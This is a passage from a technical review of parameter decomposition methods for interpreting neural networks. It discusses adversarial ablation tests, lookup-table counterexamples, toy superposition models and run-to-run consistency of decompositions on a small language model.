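If the rule held, researchers could start from single inputs, build up to narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, and eventually describe the whole network. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

### What more data can rule out

The counterexample works for a dataset of any size, as long as there is a component for every input. More data penalizes a lookup table only when there are fewer components than inputs, or when the tests switch on components that belong to other inputs.

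VPD has too few subcomponents to form a complete lookup table with one for each input. Training took 400,000 steps with 64 texts of 512 tokens per step, or about 13.1 billion token positions. With 38,912 subcomponents, that is roughly 337,000 positions per subcomponent. The GPT-2 experiment had about fifty subcomponents per token in each decomposed matrix, so a complete lookup table was easy to form.

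VPD could still build a partial table, with many narrow parts that each serve a small family of inputs. A similar problem is feature splitting, in which a method given more units replaces one general unit with several specialised ones. To test for this, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. In each run, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens, and reconstruction and sparsity stayed about the same. By contrast, transcoders, which imitate a network's MLP layers with a large set of rarely active units, used nearly all their units as the number available grew from about 4,000 to 32,000. These results are good evidence that VPD doesn't use spare capacity to memorise.

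The follow-up test is less convincing. It measures how often a unit in a smaller decomposition has several close matches in a larger one. In one type of transcoder, 57.0% of units did, compared with only 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. But subcomponents from different VPD runs rarely resemble each other closely, so few would have several matches even if splitting were common.

The strict rule also depends on having enough data. For the two inputs $a$ and $b$, there is a better lookup table:

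$$\theta_a = (1, -1), \qquad \theta_b = (0, 2).$$

These sum to exactly $(1, 1)$. On $a$, $\theta_a$ outputs 1 and $\theta_b$ outputs 0. On $b$, $\theta_a$ outputs 0 and $\theta_b$ outputs 2. Each input has its own component, and no choice of masks can reveal the table because the component an input doesn't need always contributes zero. VPD's penalty on frequently active subcomponents is also lower for the table on these two inputs, at 1 compared with about 1.58 for the single component $(1, 1)$.

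The same construction works for any matrix $W$ whose input vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The component for input $x$ is $UV^\top$, where $U = Wx$ and $V$ is chosen so that $V^\top x = 1$ and its product with every other input is zero. If every matrix is decomposed this way, all the activations inside the network stay the same, and so does the final output. A matrix that takes 768 numbers as input can have a separate component for each of up to 768 token positions, far more than two sentences contain. The construction fails once the data includes an input such as $(2, 1)$, which equals $a + b$ and needs both components.

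The suppression test on GPT-2 doesn't rule out this kind of lookup table either. Removing the direction of $\theta_b$ from the original weights $(1, 1)$ leaves $(1, 0)$, so the output on $b$ falls from 2 to 1 and the output on $a$ stays the same. Christensen and Riggs Smith observed the same pattern for their two athletes, with the effect confined to one of them. Their finding may well be right, since a genuine stored fact could also produce this pattern.

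### Searching for the worst masks

The random masks in SPD can miss large errors. Suppose 10,000 unneeded parts each push the same output by one unit, half of them up and half down. With all of them on or all of them off, the total error is zero. Random masks between 0 and 1 typically leave an error of about 29 units. But keeping every upward push and removing every downward one gives an error of 5,000 units, and random draws will essentially never produce that combination.

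Adversarial ablation searches for such combinations. As in SPD, the mask for a subcomponent is $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, where $g$ is its causal importance, but an optimiser now chooses $r$:

1. Start with some value of $r$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent.
2. Run the masked network and measure the KL divergence between its output and the original network's.
3. Compute how the divergence would change with each $r$, and move each $r$ in the direction that increases it.
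4. Clip any $r$ that has left the range from 0 to 1, and repeat.

The search can't switch off a subcomponent with importance 1. The remainder component $\Delta$ always has importance 0, so the search can switch it on or off freely. This prevents the decomposition from leaving useful computation in $\Delta$.

VPD keeps its values of $r$ from one training step to the next and updates them three times per step, because a fresh, long search at every step would take too much compute. These updates raise the adversarial loss, while the subcomponents are trained to lower it. The random and adversarial losses have equal weight. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the random loss mainly because it stops training from stalling early on, but also because it keeps the worst case from dominating training at the expense of typical masks.

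Reusing old values of $r$ has a risk. The decomposition might settle into a state where the search is stuck and the adversarial loss no longer tests anything. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start a new search on each batch and run it for longer. On 128 texts of 512 tokens each, they found:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
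| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The divergence under random masks was about 0.24 at the end of training. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The decomposition withstands a short search reasonably well but fails badly under a longer one. After 160 steps, the masked network is much worse than the equal-probability model, even though the search altered only parts that the decomposition marks as unneeded or partly unneeded.

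Bushnaq and colleagues also trained a decomposition without the adversarial loss, keeping all other settings the same. The version with the adversarial loss did much better, especially when $r$ was small, meaning that the unneeded parts were almost entirely off. This makes sense because, with thousands of independent draws, the average $r$ is always close to one half, so training on random masks almost never covers the case where nearly all the unneeded parts are off together.

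One could train on that case directly by setting each mask equal to its causal importance. Bushnaq and colleagues advise against this because, they report, almost perfect reconstruction then becomes trivial to achieve and is little evidence that the decomposition has captured more of the original computation. VPD uses this loss only as a diagnostic. The GPT-2 experiment relied heavily on a partial version of it, which keeps parts with zero importance switched off in the layers it replaces.

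### How much robustness to ask for

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring a decomposition to survive any search, however long, would reject decompositions that most researchers would accept. Their example is a network that holds more circuits than it has neurons and uses only a few of them on any input. The idle circuits each add a little interference to the output, but these contributions are unrelated to each other, so they mostly cancel and the network works. A search can keep the idle circuits that push the output up and remove those that push it down, as in the example with 10,000 parts, so that the interference adds up to a large error. Under a strict reading of the requirement, every idle circuit would therefore count as important on every input.

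To avoid this, their evaluation makes the search use the same values of $r$ for every text in a batch. Interference differs between inputs, so masks that exploit it on one text should have little effect on the others. A systematic fault, such as a lookup table's filler, would show up on many texts at once. They give the example of someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology by switching off the subcomponents that matter only in biological contexts. It would be a problem if this made the model worse on other subjects in general, but much less of a problem if it did so only on one sentence that happened to be sensitive to switching off that exact combination of subcomponents.

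The values in the table come from searches with this restriction, so interference on individual texts is a poor explanation for a divergence of 40.2. Some of the divergence may still come from tuning to the particular batch, since the search controls tens of thousands of masks. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition less robust than they would like and suspect that much better is possible.

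Part of the failure could also come from testing pieces that are too small. VPD masks each rank-1 subcomponent separately, even when several of them belong to one larger component. Suppose two unneeded subcomponents always work together as part of one component and cancel each other. Masking the whole component would scale both by the same factor and cause no error, but VPD can remove one and keep the other, which breaks the cancellation. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters in practice.

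They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations people will actually perform, and on which inputs, and asking for a decomposition that is unlikely to fail on those. They also concede that idle circuits are slightly involved in the computation, so a description that omits them is much shorter but only mostly faithful.

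This practical standard is sensible for editing a model, where one can list the planned edits and test them. It is less helpful for deciding whether someone has found the network's mechanism. The same decomposition looks fairly good after 20 search steps and terrible after 160, and the standard gives no basis for choosing which result should count.

### Selecting the parts behind one prediction

With a full decomposition, one can also study a single behaviour by selecting the parts that matter for one prediction. Those parts have already been fitted to the whole dataset, rather than to a few examples. Bushnaq and colleagues used this approach on the prompt "The princess lost her crown", where the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost".

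They froze all the subcomponents and adjusted only their importances, starting from the values that the full decomposition assigned on this prompt. Importances that started at zero stayed at zero. They adjusted the rest using one loss that rewards a high probability of "her" and another that penalises total importance. With only one prompt, they couldn't share masks across texts to keep the adversarial search from exploiting interference. Instead, they let the search control only the subcomponents that were already active on the prompt, and masked the others at random.

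They made the selection with three kinds of masks:

| Masks during selection | Subcomponents kept | "her" with masks equal to importances | "her" with random masks | "her" with adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Random only | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Equal to importances | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

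The six selected subcomponents are easy to interpret. Four carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through the attention layer in the last block. The other two respond to the verb and make an object pronoun more likely. The six also work on "The lady lost her crown", where they again give "her" a probability of 0.895, although this falls to 0.275 under random masks.

But under adversarial masks the six almost never predict "her". They can produce the word when everything else is off, but they don't suppress the parts of the model that make other words more likely. The selection of 150 includes many more of the components that suppress those parts. It is still incomplete, since it gives "her" a probability of 0.443 under adversarial masks, below the original 0.586.

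Bushnaq and colleagues note that the small selections often do better at the task than the original model, which they take as another sign that these selections are unfaithful. This is weak evidence, because the selection of 150 also raises the probability of "her" to 1.000 when the masks equal the importances. Their loss rewards a higher probability of "her" without limit, so any selection would tend to exceed the original model's probability. They describe an alternative loss for matching the original model's whole distribution at that position, which would remove this incentive.

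It is easy to draw further conclusions from a small selection of subcomponents, as the corresponding prompt about a prince shows. That prompt also yielded six subcomponents, and running those six on the princess prompt produced "his". Bushnaq and colleagues take this to suggest that "his" is the model's default unless something signals a woman. The six for the prince aren't robust to adversarial masks either, so this result alone is weak evidence about the original model. Better support comes from a direct test on the original model, in which removing one of the subcomponents that carry femaleness changes the top prediction for the princess from "her" to "his".

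Their clearest comparison with the original model uses the prompt "< u , v >", where the model has to close the angled bracket after "v" and gives the correct token a probability of 0.547. Adversarial selection kept 158 subcomponents. They then removed the selected subcomponents that write the output of the second block's attention layer at "v":

- In the original model, the probability fell to 0.015.
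- In the selection with adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021.
- In the selection with masks equal to importances, it stayed at about 1.000.

The original model depends on that attention layer here, but a researcher who looked only at masks equal to importances would conclude that the layer was unnecessary.

In all these cases the subcomponents were fixed in advance, so none could be created to fit the prompt. Selecting among them still gave a misleading answer when the selection had to pass only the easier tests. Fitting the subcomponents themselves to one prompt leaves much more freedom.

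Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the existing work on circuits. Many methods learn a mask over a network's neurons, attention heads or individual weights, and keep the smallest set that preserves performance on a task. They test that set with the other parts removed, but not with adversarially chosen parts fully or partly restored. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that such subnetworks would still perform the task under adversarial masks, and so doubt that they are mechanistically faithful.

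The argument is plausible, but the test was not run on subnetworks from other methods. The evidence comes from selections of the paper's own subcomponents, on a few prompts and one small model. Other methods usually fit one mask to many examples of a task, which leaves less freedom than fitting it to a single prompt. A subnetwork found this way can still show that certain parts are enough to perform a task when the rest are off. Claiming that the rest play no role in the original network would require testing what happens when some of them are turned back on.

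## A toy model decomposed on one input feature

In the discussion of the forum post *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), a reader worried that the method might learn mechanisms that don't correspond to the model's own. APD's developers thought their strict definition of an inactive part might prevent this. But turning unneeded parts back on can expose a false explanation only on the inputs where someone tries it, and on a single input, a part can satisfy the definition perfectly and still be mostly arbitrary.

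### A number that no mask can detect

A small example constructed for this report shows where the freedom comes from. Let a layer have the weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and let the dataset consist of the single input $(1, 0)$, for which the correct output is $(2, 0)$. For any number $t$, one can split the weights into a rank-1 part and a remainder:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2t \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1-2t \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

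The rank-1 part reads the direction $V = (1, t)$ and writes the direction $U = (2, 0)$. On the input $(1, 0)$ it outputs $(2, 0)$ whatever $t$ is, because $t$ only multiplies the second number, which is zero. The remainder outputs $(0, 0)$, so its mask makes no difference. Random masks and adversarial ablation therefore both give an error of zero. The two matrices always sum to $W$ and the total causal importance is always 1, so every value of $t$ has the same loss.

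The values behave very differently on the input $(0, 1)$, where the original output is $(1, 3)$:

| $t$ | First row of the rank-1 part | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) with the part ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 3) |
| 1/2 | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| 50 | (2, 100) | (2, 0) | (−99, 3) |

Ablating the part shifts the output on $(0, 1)$ by $2t$. Choosing $t = 1/2$ is a tempting mistake because the part is then just the first row of $W$.

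Adding $(0, 1)$ to the data determines $t$. With the remainder on and the part multiplied by a mask $m$, the output on this input is $(1 - 2t(1-m),\ 3)$, which is correct for every $m$ only if $t = 0$. A decomposition could also remove the error by marking the part as important on $(0, 1)$, but that raises the minimality loss, whereas setting $t = 0$ does not.

The solution depends on which extra input is used. If it is $(1, 1)$ instead, the solution with the lowest loss is $t = -1$, because the part then reads $1 - 1 = 0$ and is unnecessary on the new input. This makes the part a small lookup table that responds to the first feature when it appears alone but not when the second feature is also present. If the data contain both extra inputs, each solution makes the part unnecessary on one of them, so the more common input determines $t$. Features are usually sparse, meaning that most are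 absent from any one input, so the second feature appears alone more often than with the first, and $t = 0$ has the lower loss. The extra data should therefore resemble the network's normal inputs.

### Arbitrary weights in a trained network

Vigouroux and Sharkey found the same freedom in a trained network, a version of the toy model of superposition with five features and two hidden dimensions. This version has an extra identity matrix in the middle:

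$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\, W x + b).$$

The encoder $W$ compresses five numbers into two, the identity matrix $I$ passes the two on unchanged, and the decoder $W^\top$ expands them back into five. The network learns to reproduce its input, which is mostly zeros.

The correct decomposition of the encoder is known to be one part per column, as in the version without the identity matrix. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed this network on its full range of inputs and recovered that answer almost exactly. Five subcomponents pointed in the same directions as the five columns, their lengths were within about 1% of the correct ones on average, and the spare subcomponents shrank to almost nothing. The identity matrix came out as two subcomponents. The older method, APD, failed on this network.

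Vigouroux and Sharkey then ran SPD with feature 2 as the only active input. An encoder subcomponent has five input weights, one per feature, and this dataset constrains only the weight for feature 2. The run recovered the correct weights for that feature, but the weights for the other four were arbitrary. It also left many dead subcomponents (ones that never become important) with nonzero weights for every feature except feature 2.

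Like the remainder in the small example, the dead subcomponents supply the missing columns and cancel the arbitrary weights. They can't have weights for feature 2, because masking them would then change the only output that the losses check. A researcher who examined the active subcomponent to find out what else it responds to would be interpreting arbitrary weights.

### Training on two streams of data

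Bushnaq and colleagues suggested in the VPD paper that decomposing a model on a subset of its data might take much less compute than decomposing it on all of it. Vigouroux and Sharkey developed targeted parameter decomposition, which does this and also constrains the directions that the subset leaves free. It uses target data, which the subcomponents have to explain, and non-target data from the network's ordinary training distribution, which they only have to leave undisturbed.

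In each test run, the method replaces a weight matrix with

$$W' = \sum_i m_i\, U_i V_i^\top + m_\Delta \Big(W - \sum_i U_i V_i^\top\Big),$$

where the expression in brackets is the remainder component $\Delta$ and each $m$ is a mask. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of target data and a batch of non-target data. Vigouroux and Sharkey made the two batches equally large.
2. Use an auxiliary network to predict the causal importance of every subcomponent on both batches.
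3. On the target batch, choose the masks adversarially. Each subcomponent's mask can be anywhere from its importance to 1, and the mask on $\Delta$ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Measure the difference from the original output. (A second loss with random masks helps early in training.)
4. On the non-target batch, leave $\Delta$ fully on and draw the subcomponents' masks at random between their importances and 1. Measure the difference from the original output again.
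5. Add up the causal importances on both batches for the minimality loss. The non-target batch gets double weight, because fewer subcomponents are active on it.
6. Combine the training signals from both batches and update the decomposition once.

Ablating $\Delta$ on target data forces the subcomponents to produce the output by themselves. $\Delta$ stays on for non-target data so that the subcomponents don't have to account for those inputs. If all the masks are 1, the subcomponents and $\Delta$ add up to exactly $W$, so an error can arise only from ablating a subcomponent that the input uses.

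The two-by-two example has $(1, 0)$ as the target input and $(0, 1)$ as the non-target input. If the part has importance 0 on $(0, 1)$, its average squared error under random masks is $4t^2/3$, so training pushes $t$ towards zero. If minimality counted only the target data, the decomposition could keep any $t$ by marking the part as important on $(0, 1)$ without penalty, but step 5 removes this option.

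Counting both streams also determines what ends up in $\Delta$. A mechanism used only on non-target inputs can move into $\Delta$, where it adds nothing to the minimality loss, but one used on both kinds of input has to stay among the subcomponents because the target batch requires it while $\Delta$ is off.

With feature 2 as the target, this method recovered one subcomponent for each of the network's three matrices. The encoder and decoder subcomponents were similar to their counterparts in the full decomposition, so the ordinary data had removed the arbitrary weights.

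Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, also start from the problem that a weight matrix generally allows many decompositions, but they propose a different constraint. They learn a set of features in the network's activations together with the weight parts, and let each feature switch one part on or off. They also compare each matrix's output with that of its parts, rather than comparing the network's final outputs. This helps with large models, but by itself it doesn't remove the freedom studied here. In the two-by-two example, the part produces the matrix's correct output on $(1, 0)$ for every $t$, so the comparison can't distinguish between values of $t$. Cao and colleagues trained each decomposition on two billion tokens, and such varied data leave far fewer directions free.

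### Mechanisms with more than one dimension

The targeted method decomposed the identity matrix in the five-feature network differently from the encoder and decoder. With feature 2 as the target, it found a single subcomponent that maps the hidden representation of feature 2 to itself. This is only part of the matrix, which maps every direction in the plane to itself.

When only feature 2 is active, every hidden activation lies on one line. A single rank-1 part can leave them all unchanged, and a second part would only add to the minimality loss. The non-target data don't make the decomposition recover the rest of the matrix, because $\Delta$ can supply it without penalty. With features 1, 2 and 3 as the target, the hidden activations span the whole plane. No rank-1 matrix can leave them all unchanged, so the decomposition needs two parts, and Vigouroux and Sharkey recovered the complete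 identity matrix. By the same reasoning, two target features would be enough to recover it.

The slice also can't respond to feature 2 alone. A part that reads the direction $V$ outputs zero only for inputs perpendicular to $V$, which form a single line in a plane. The other four features are represented along different lines in the hidden space, so at least three of them pass partly through the recovered part.

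Even unlimited data don't determine how to split the complete matrix into two parts. Perpendicular directions give one family of splits, but the directions don't have to be perpendicular. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

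All four matrices on the right have rank 1. More generally, suppose a matrix of rank $r$ is the product $AB$, where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows. Each column of $A$ with the matching row of $B$ gives one rank-1 part. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$,

$$AB = (AM)(M^{-1}B),$$

which gives a different set of $r$ parts with the same sum. $M$ contains $r^2$ numbers, of which $r$ only rescale a $U$ and its $V$ in opposite directions. That leaves $r(r-1)$ free numbers, which is 2 for the identity matrix here and 2,450 for a matrix of rank 50.

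The minimality loss narrows this choice a little. One can choose the two parts so that an input with only feature 1 active needs just the first part, and an input with only feature 2 active needs just the second part. Inputs with any of the other three features active still need both. But if all five features are equally common, any other pair of features works equally well, so ten splits tie for the lowest loss.

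Using five parts, one for each feature, doesn't help either. If the hidden directions form a regular pentagon, as they can after training, five full-strength parts sum to 2.5 times the identity matrix. Scaling each part by 0.4 corrects the sum, but then each feature gets only 0.4 of its value from its own part and the rest from the others. Only the sum of the two parts is stable. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore call the individual subcomponents of such a mechanism meaningless and see no reason to expect them to match between runs.

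In the online discussion of the SPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, a commenter disagreed that the matrix should stay whole. The commenter argued that when five features pass through a rotation or an identity matrix, the important information is five separate maps, one per feature, and that a method that doesn't find them is flawed. One of the paper's authors replied that splitting the matrix is undesirable if the network applies the same linear transformation to everything rather than computing something different for each feature.

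The author's position seems right if the aim is to describe what one could change in the weights. A $2 \times 2$ matrix is determined by what it does to two independent directions. If it leaves features 1 and 3 unchanged, it leaves everything unchanged, so no edit to this matrix can block feature 2 while letting the other four through.

A narrow target can also merge mechanisms that a full decomposition would separate. Return to the weights $W$ with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$, but now let the target be $(1, 1)$ and the non-target inputs be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The natural decomposition has one part per column. The target needs both parts and each non-target input needs one, so the total importance is 4. A single part with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$ is cheaper:

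- On $(1, 1)$ it gives the correct output $(3, 3)$, and the remainder gives zero.
- On $(0, 1)$ it gives zero, so this input doesn't need it.
- On $(1, 0)$ the output is correct if the part stays on, which costs 1.

The total importance is only 2, although this part matches neither column. A part that reads the second number instead of the first does equally well. The non-target data therefore leave two possible solutions, both wrong. Both fail once $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ become target inputs, because the part would then have to give the right output on each with the remainder off. Vigouroux and Sharkey also observed merging when they applied the method to language models, and advise choosing target data that separate the components of interest.

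### Three features out of a hundred

Vigouroux and Sharkey measured the savings on a larger toy network, the toy model of compressed computation, which has 100 input features and 50 neurons. APD and SPD disagreed on this network. For each feature $x_i$, the network should output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. A full decomposition of the matrix that leads into the neurons finds 100 mechanisms, one per feature.

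With features 5, 10 and 15 as the target, the targeted method found exactly the three corresponding mechanisms. The predicted importances were also correct on ordinary inputs, where the three subcomponents didn't switch on for the other 97 features. Five subcomponent slots per matrix were enough for a good reconstruction, compared with at least 100 for the full decomposition, so the targeted version needs much less memory. It converged in about 500 steps instead of 2,500. The computation saved may differ from fivefold, because every targeted step runs two batches, but each run also takes less computation with the smaller decomposition.

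This success applies to the matrix that leads into the neurons, whose mechanisms are each rank 1. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the matrix leading out of the neurons is a single mechanism of rank 50, which makes it more like the identity matrix. If that is right, a decomposition that targets three features can recover only part of it, as happened with the identity matrix.

### Whether the toy models are too easy

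One objection to these results is that the tests are too easy. In the simplest toy models, each neuron or each weight belongs to exactly one mechanism. Every column of the five-feature encoder, for instance, belongs to one feature, so decomposing it only requires grouping the weights by feature. In a language model, one neuron probably takes part in many mechanisms. A ReLU neuron responds to the total of its inputs, so removing one mechanism's contribution may change how the neuron responds to another's. The weights of such a network may not be a sum of parts that one can remove separately.

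The compressed-computation model seemed to answer this objection because it has twice as many functions to compute as neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, argue that it doesn't. The network stores its 100 features along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, so when the network reads a feature back, it picks up a little of the others. The neurons can lower the loss by correcting these errors. Bhagat and colleagues show that the task is equivalent to training the neurons alone to output

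$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the overlaps.

With $M$ set to zero, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. A network trained with $M$ and then without it immediately fell back to the same level. The advantage of the network trained with $M$ therefore seems to come from the noise rather than from computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. That network still spreads each feature over several neurons, so finding the right three mechanisms was not trivial. But this success is weak evidence about networks that really compute more functions than they have neurons.

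In the discussion of the SPD paper, the author who defended keeping linear maps whole conceded that this makes the model a worse testbed than the researchers had hoped. The author answered the broader objection with a theoretical argument. In the team's constructions for running many small circuits on shared neurons, the circuits' weights sum to the weights of the whole network, and the author had been unable to devise a general scheme in which they don't. The circuits interfere with each other, but each has its own vector of weights. This is some reason to think such networks can be decomposed. It is much weaker evidence that trained networks are built that way, or that the training procedure would find the right parts if they are.

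Bushnaq and colleagues describe a network whose parts a decomposition method can miss. Its 64 rank-1 circuits share layers of width 21, and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight with the same input or output neurons, so each group sums to a rank-1 matrix. A decomposition into eight merged parts needs only one part per input, as does the correct decomposition into 64, so the minimality loss can't distinguish the two.

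VPD's penalty on frequently active subcomponents can distinguish separate parts from a merged one. If a batch uses each circuit in a group once, the penalty is $8 \log_2 2 = 8$ for the separate parts and $8 \log_2 9 \approx 25$ for the merged one. Vigouroux and Sharkey do not list this penalty among the losses for their language-model runs.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) provide a harder test in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the connection that let the noise into the output and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily, so ignoring half of the features results in a very high loss. The resulting network handles all 100 features about equally well. The best solution they tried without shared neurons has about 26 times the loss of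 the trained network.

They also worked out how the network does this. Each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the combinations of 10 to 12 features. To check that the combination identifies the feature, they moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. For every pair of features with the same number of neurons, the network's strongest output was then the one for the second feature.

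Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say they will use this network to test parameter decomposition. The matrix into the neurons may still be easy to decompose in their simplified version, because each feature again has its own column. The outgoing matrix should be a more informative test. It is nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the incoming matrix (the pseudoinverse is the linear map that comes closest to undoing a matrix), so it could reasonably be decomposed as one mechanism or as 100.

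Parameter decomposition is meant partly to separate a network's real circuits from the interference between overlapping directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that nobody has tested whether it does so on a network where the interference is known in advance.

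## Two Python import prompts decomposed from different random starts

A language model has no known decomposition to compare the recovered parts with, so Vigouroux and Sharkey used two consistency checks. If the data and the losses determine the mechanisms, runs that start from different random values should produce similar parts. The parts found for two prompts together should also roughly match those found for each prompt separately.

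They ran both checks on the four-block model that VPD had decomposed in full, using only two target prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Python programmers almost always shorten these libraries to "np" and "pd", and the model completes both lines correctly. The non-target data came from the Pile, the text the model was trained on.

Each prompt has three tokens, the first of which is "import". A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so "import" produces the same activations in both prompts, and each weight matrix receives at most five different activation vectors from the target data. The decomposition had room for 1,920 subcomponents and used 77. Training took 30,000 steps, with the adversarial loss switched on only for the last fifth.

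### Matching the parts of two runs

To compare two runs, Vigouroux and Sharkey paired each subcomponent in use in one run with the most similar one in the other. They measured similarity by the cosine between the two rank-1 matrices, each written out as one long list of numbers. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For rank-1 matrices, this cosine is a product:

$$\cos(U_aV_a^\top,\;U_bV_b^\top) = \cos(U_a,U_b)\,\cos(V_a,V_b).$$

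A pair therefore scores highly only if the input directions and the output directions are both closely aligned. If the cosine is 0.9 between the input directions and 0.9 between the output directions, it is 0.81 between the matrices.

Choosing the best match always produces some similarity by chance. To measure this, they also matched the first run against an untrained version of the second, with random values. The two trained runs agreed strongly compared with this baseline. The $V$ vectors were especially similar, while the $U$ vectors in the attention layers' query and key matrices were somewhat less so.

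Full decompositions of the same model agree much less. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with different seeds and found an average best-match cosine of 0.481 for $U$ and 0.516 for $V$, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents on both. For the whole rank-1 matrices, the average was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained ones.

The two comparisons differ in ways that favour the full decomposition. The full-data figures seem to come from matching the $U$ and $V$ vectors separately, which can only raise the averages, and with thousands of subcomponents there are more candidates for a chance match. These differences can't explain why the targeted runs agree better. A likelier reason is that the targeted problem is much smaller, with five activation vectors per matrix to account for. The targeted comparison also covers just two runs.

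For the check on nested targets, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model on each prompt alone and looked for the 77 joint subcomponents in the results:

| Where the joint subcomponent has a strong match | Number |
|---|---|
| Only in the "numpy" decomposition | 18 |
| Only in the "pandas" decomposition | 19 |
| In both | 32 |
| In neither | 8 |

So 69 of the 77, or about 90%, reappear when the model is decomposed on a single prompt. Even a good method should produce some mismatches, because adding a prompt can reveal more of a multidimensional mechanism.

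### Why two runs can differ

Vigouroux and Sharkey list five reasons why two decompositions may not have the same parts, and they consider only some of them undesirable:

1. The parts are unfaithful. They produce the right outputs by a computation unrelated to the network's own.
2. The parts have drifted. The overall computation is right, but matrices that work together have shifted the directions they use to communicate.
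3. A mechanism has a rank above 1, so its split into rank-1 parts is arbitrary.
4. Narrow target data have merged parts that belong to different mechanisms.
5. Training stopped before the decomposition had fully settled.

An unfaithful part makes the decomposition wrong, but an arbitrary split of a higher-rank mechanism is harmless if one interprets only the sum of the pieces. Drift and merging are harder to judge.

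The attention layers show how drift can happen. A query matrix $W_Q$ turns the activation at one token into a query, a key matrix $W_K$ turns the activation at another into a key, and their dot product determines how much attention the first token pays to the second. Suppose one rotates the outputs of both matrices by the same rotation $R$. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity,

$$(R\,W_Q x_i)^\top (R\,W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top R^\top R\,W_K x_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j).$$

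This rotation leaves the attention scores exactly the same. In a decomposition, it replaces each $U$ in the query and key matrices with $RU$ and doesn't change any $V$. That fits the results, where the $V$ vectors agreed between runs and the query and key $U$ vectors agreed less well.

Adversarial ablation is meant to prevent drift by mixing original and decomposed matrices. Take the query $(2, 0)$ and the key $(3, 1)$, whose dot product is 6. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives $(0, 2)$ and $(-1, 3)$ and leaves the dot product unchanged. But if the search turns the remainder component fully on in the key matrix and leaves it off in the query matrix, the rotated query is multiplied by the original key, and the dot product drops to 2. Multiplying the original query by the rotated key gives −2.

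Small rotations are much harder to detect this way. When a query and key point in the same direction, rotating only one of them by 10 degrees lowers the score by 1.5%. If two runs drift by 10 degrees in opposite directions, their $U$ vectors have a cosine of 0.94. Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently saw less stable $U$ vectors in these matrices and take this as a sign of residual drift. The adversarial loss was on only briefly, which may have contributed.

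This model has less room for exact drift than the equation suggests. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, it uses rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key. In the standard form, an attention head with 128 dimensions has 64 planes, each with its own rotation speed. An extra rotation preserves the scores at every distance between tokens only if it stays within those planes, which leaves 64 free angles per head, compared with 8,128 without position embeddings. But the two prompts contain only distances of zero, one and two tokens, so the target data alone allow more freedom than this.

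Vigouroux and Sharkey expect similar drift between the two matrices of an MLP, in the $U$ vectors of the first and the $V$ vectors of the second. A nonlinear function sits between those matrices, so a general rotation would change the output at least slightly, but small shifts could still have little effect.

### Seventy-seven parts instead of 1,708

Merging has a much larger effect on the number of parts. The two prompts activate at least 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition, about 22 times as many as the targeted decomposition uses.

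Suppose the full decomposition has two subcomponents in the same matrix that are always active together on the target data, with $V_1^\top x = 3$ and $V_2^\top x = 2$. Their combined output is then always $3U_1 + 2U_2$. A single subcomponent with $U = 3U_1 + 2U_2$ and $V^\top x = 1$ can produce the same output, which halves the total causal importance. The two may be active separately on ordinary text, but the targeted decomposition doesn't have to account for that text.

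These prompts provide only five activation vectors, which limits how finely any method could split the matrices. One rank-1 part per vector is enough to reproduce a matrix's output on all five, so the minimality loss does not favor keeping more. The 77 subcomponents average about three per matrix, while the full decomposition uses about 71 per matrix on the same prompts.

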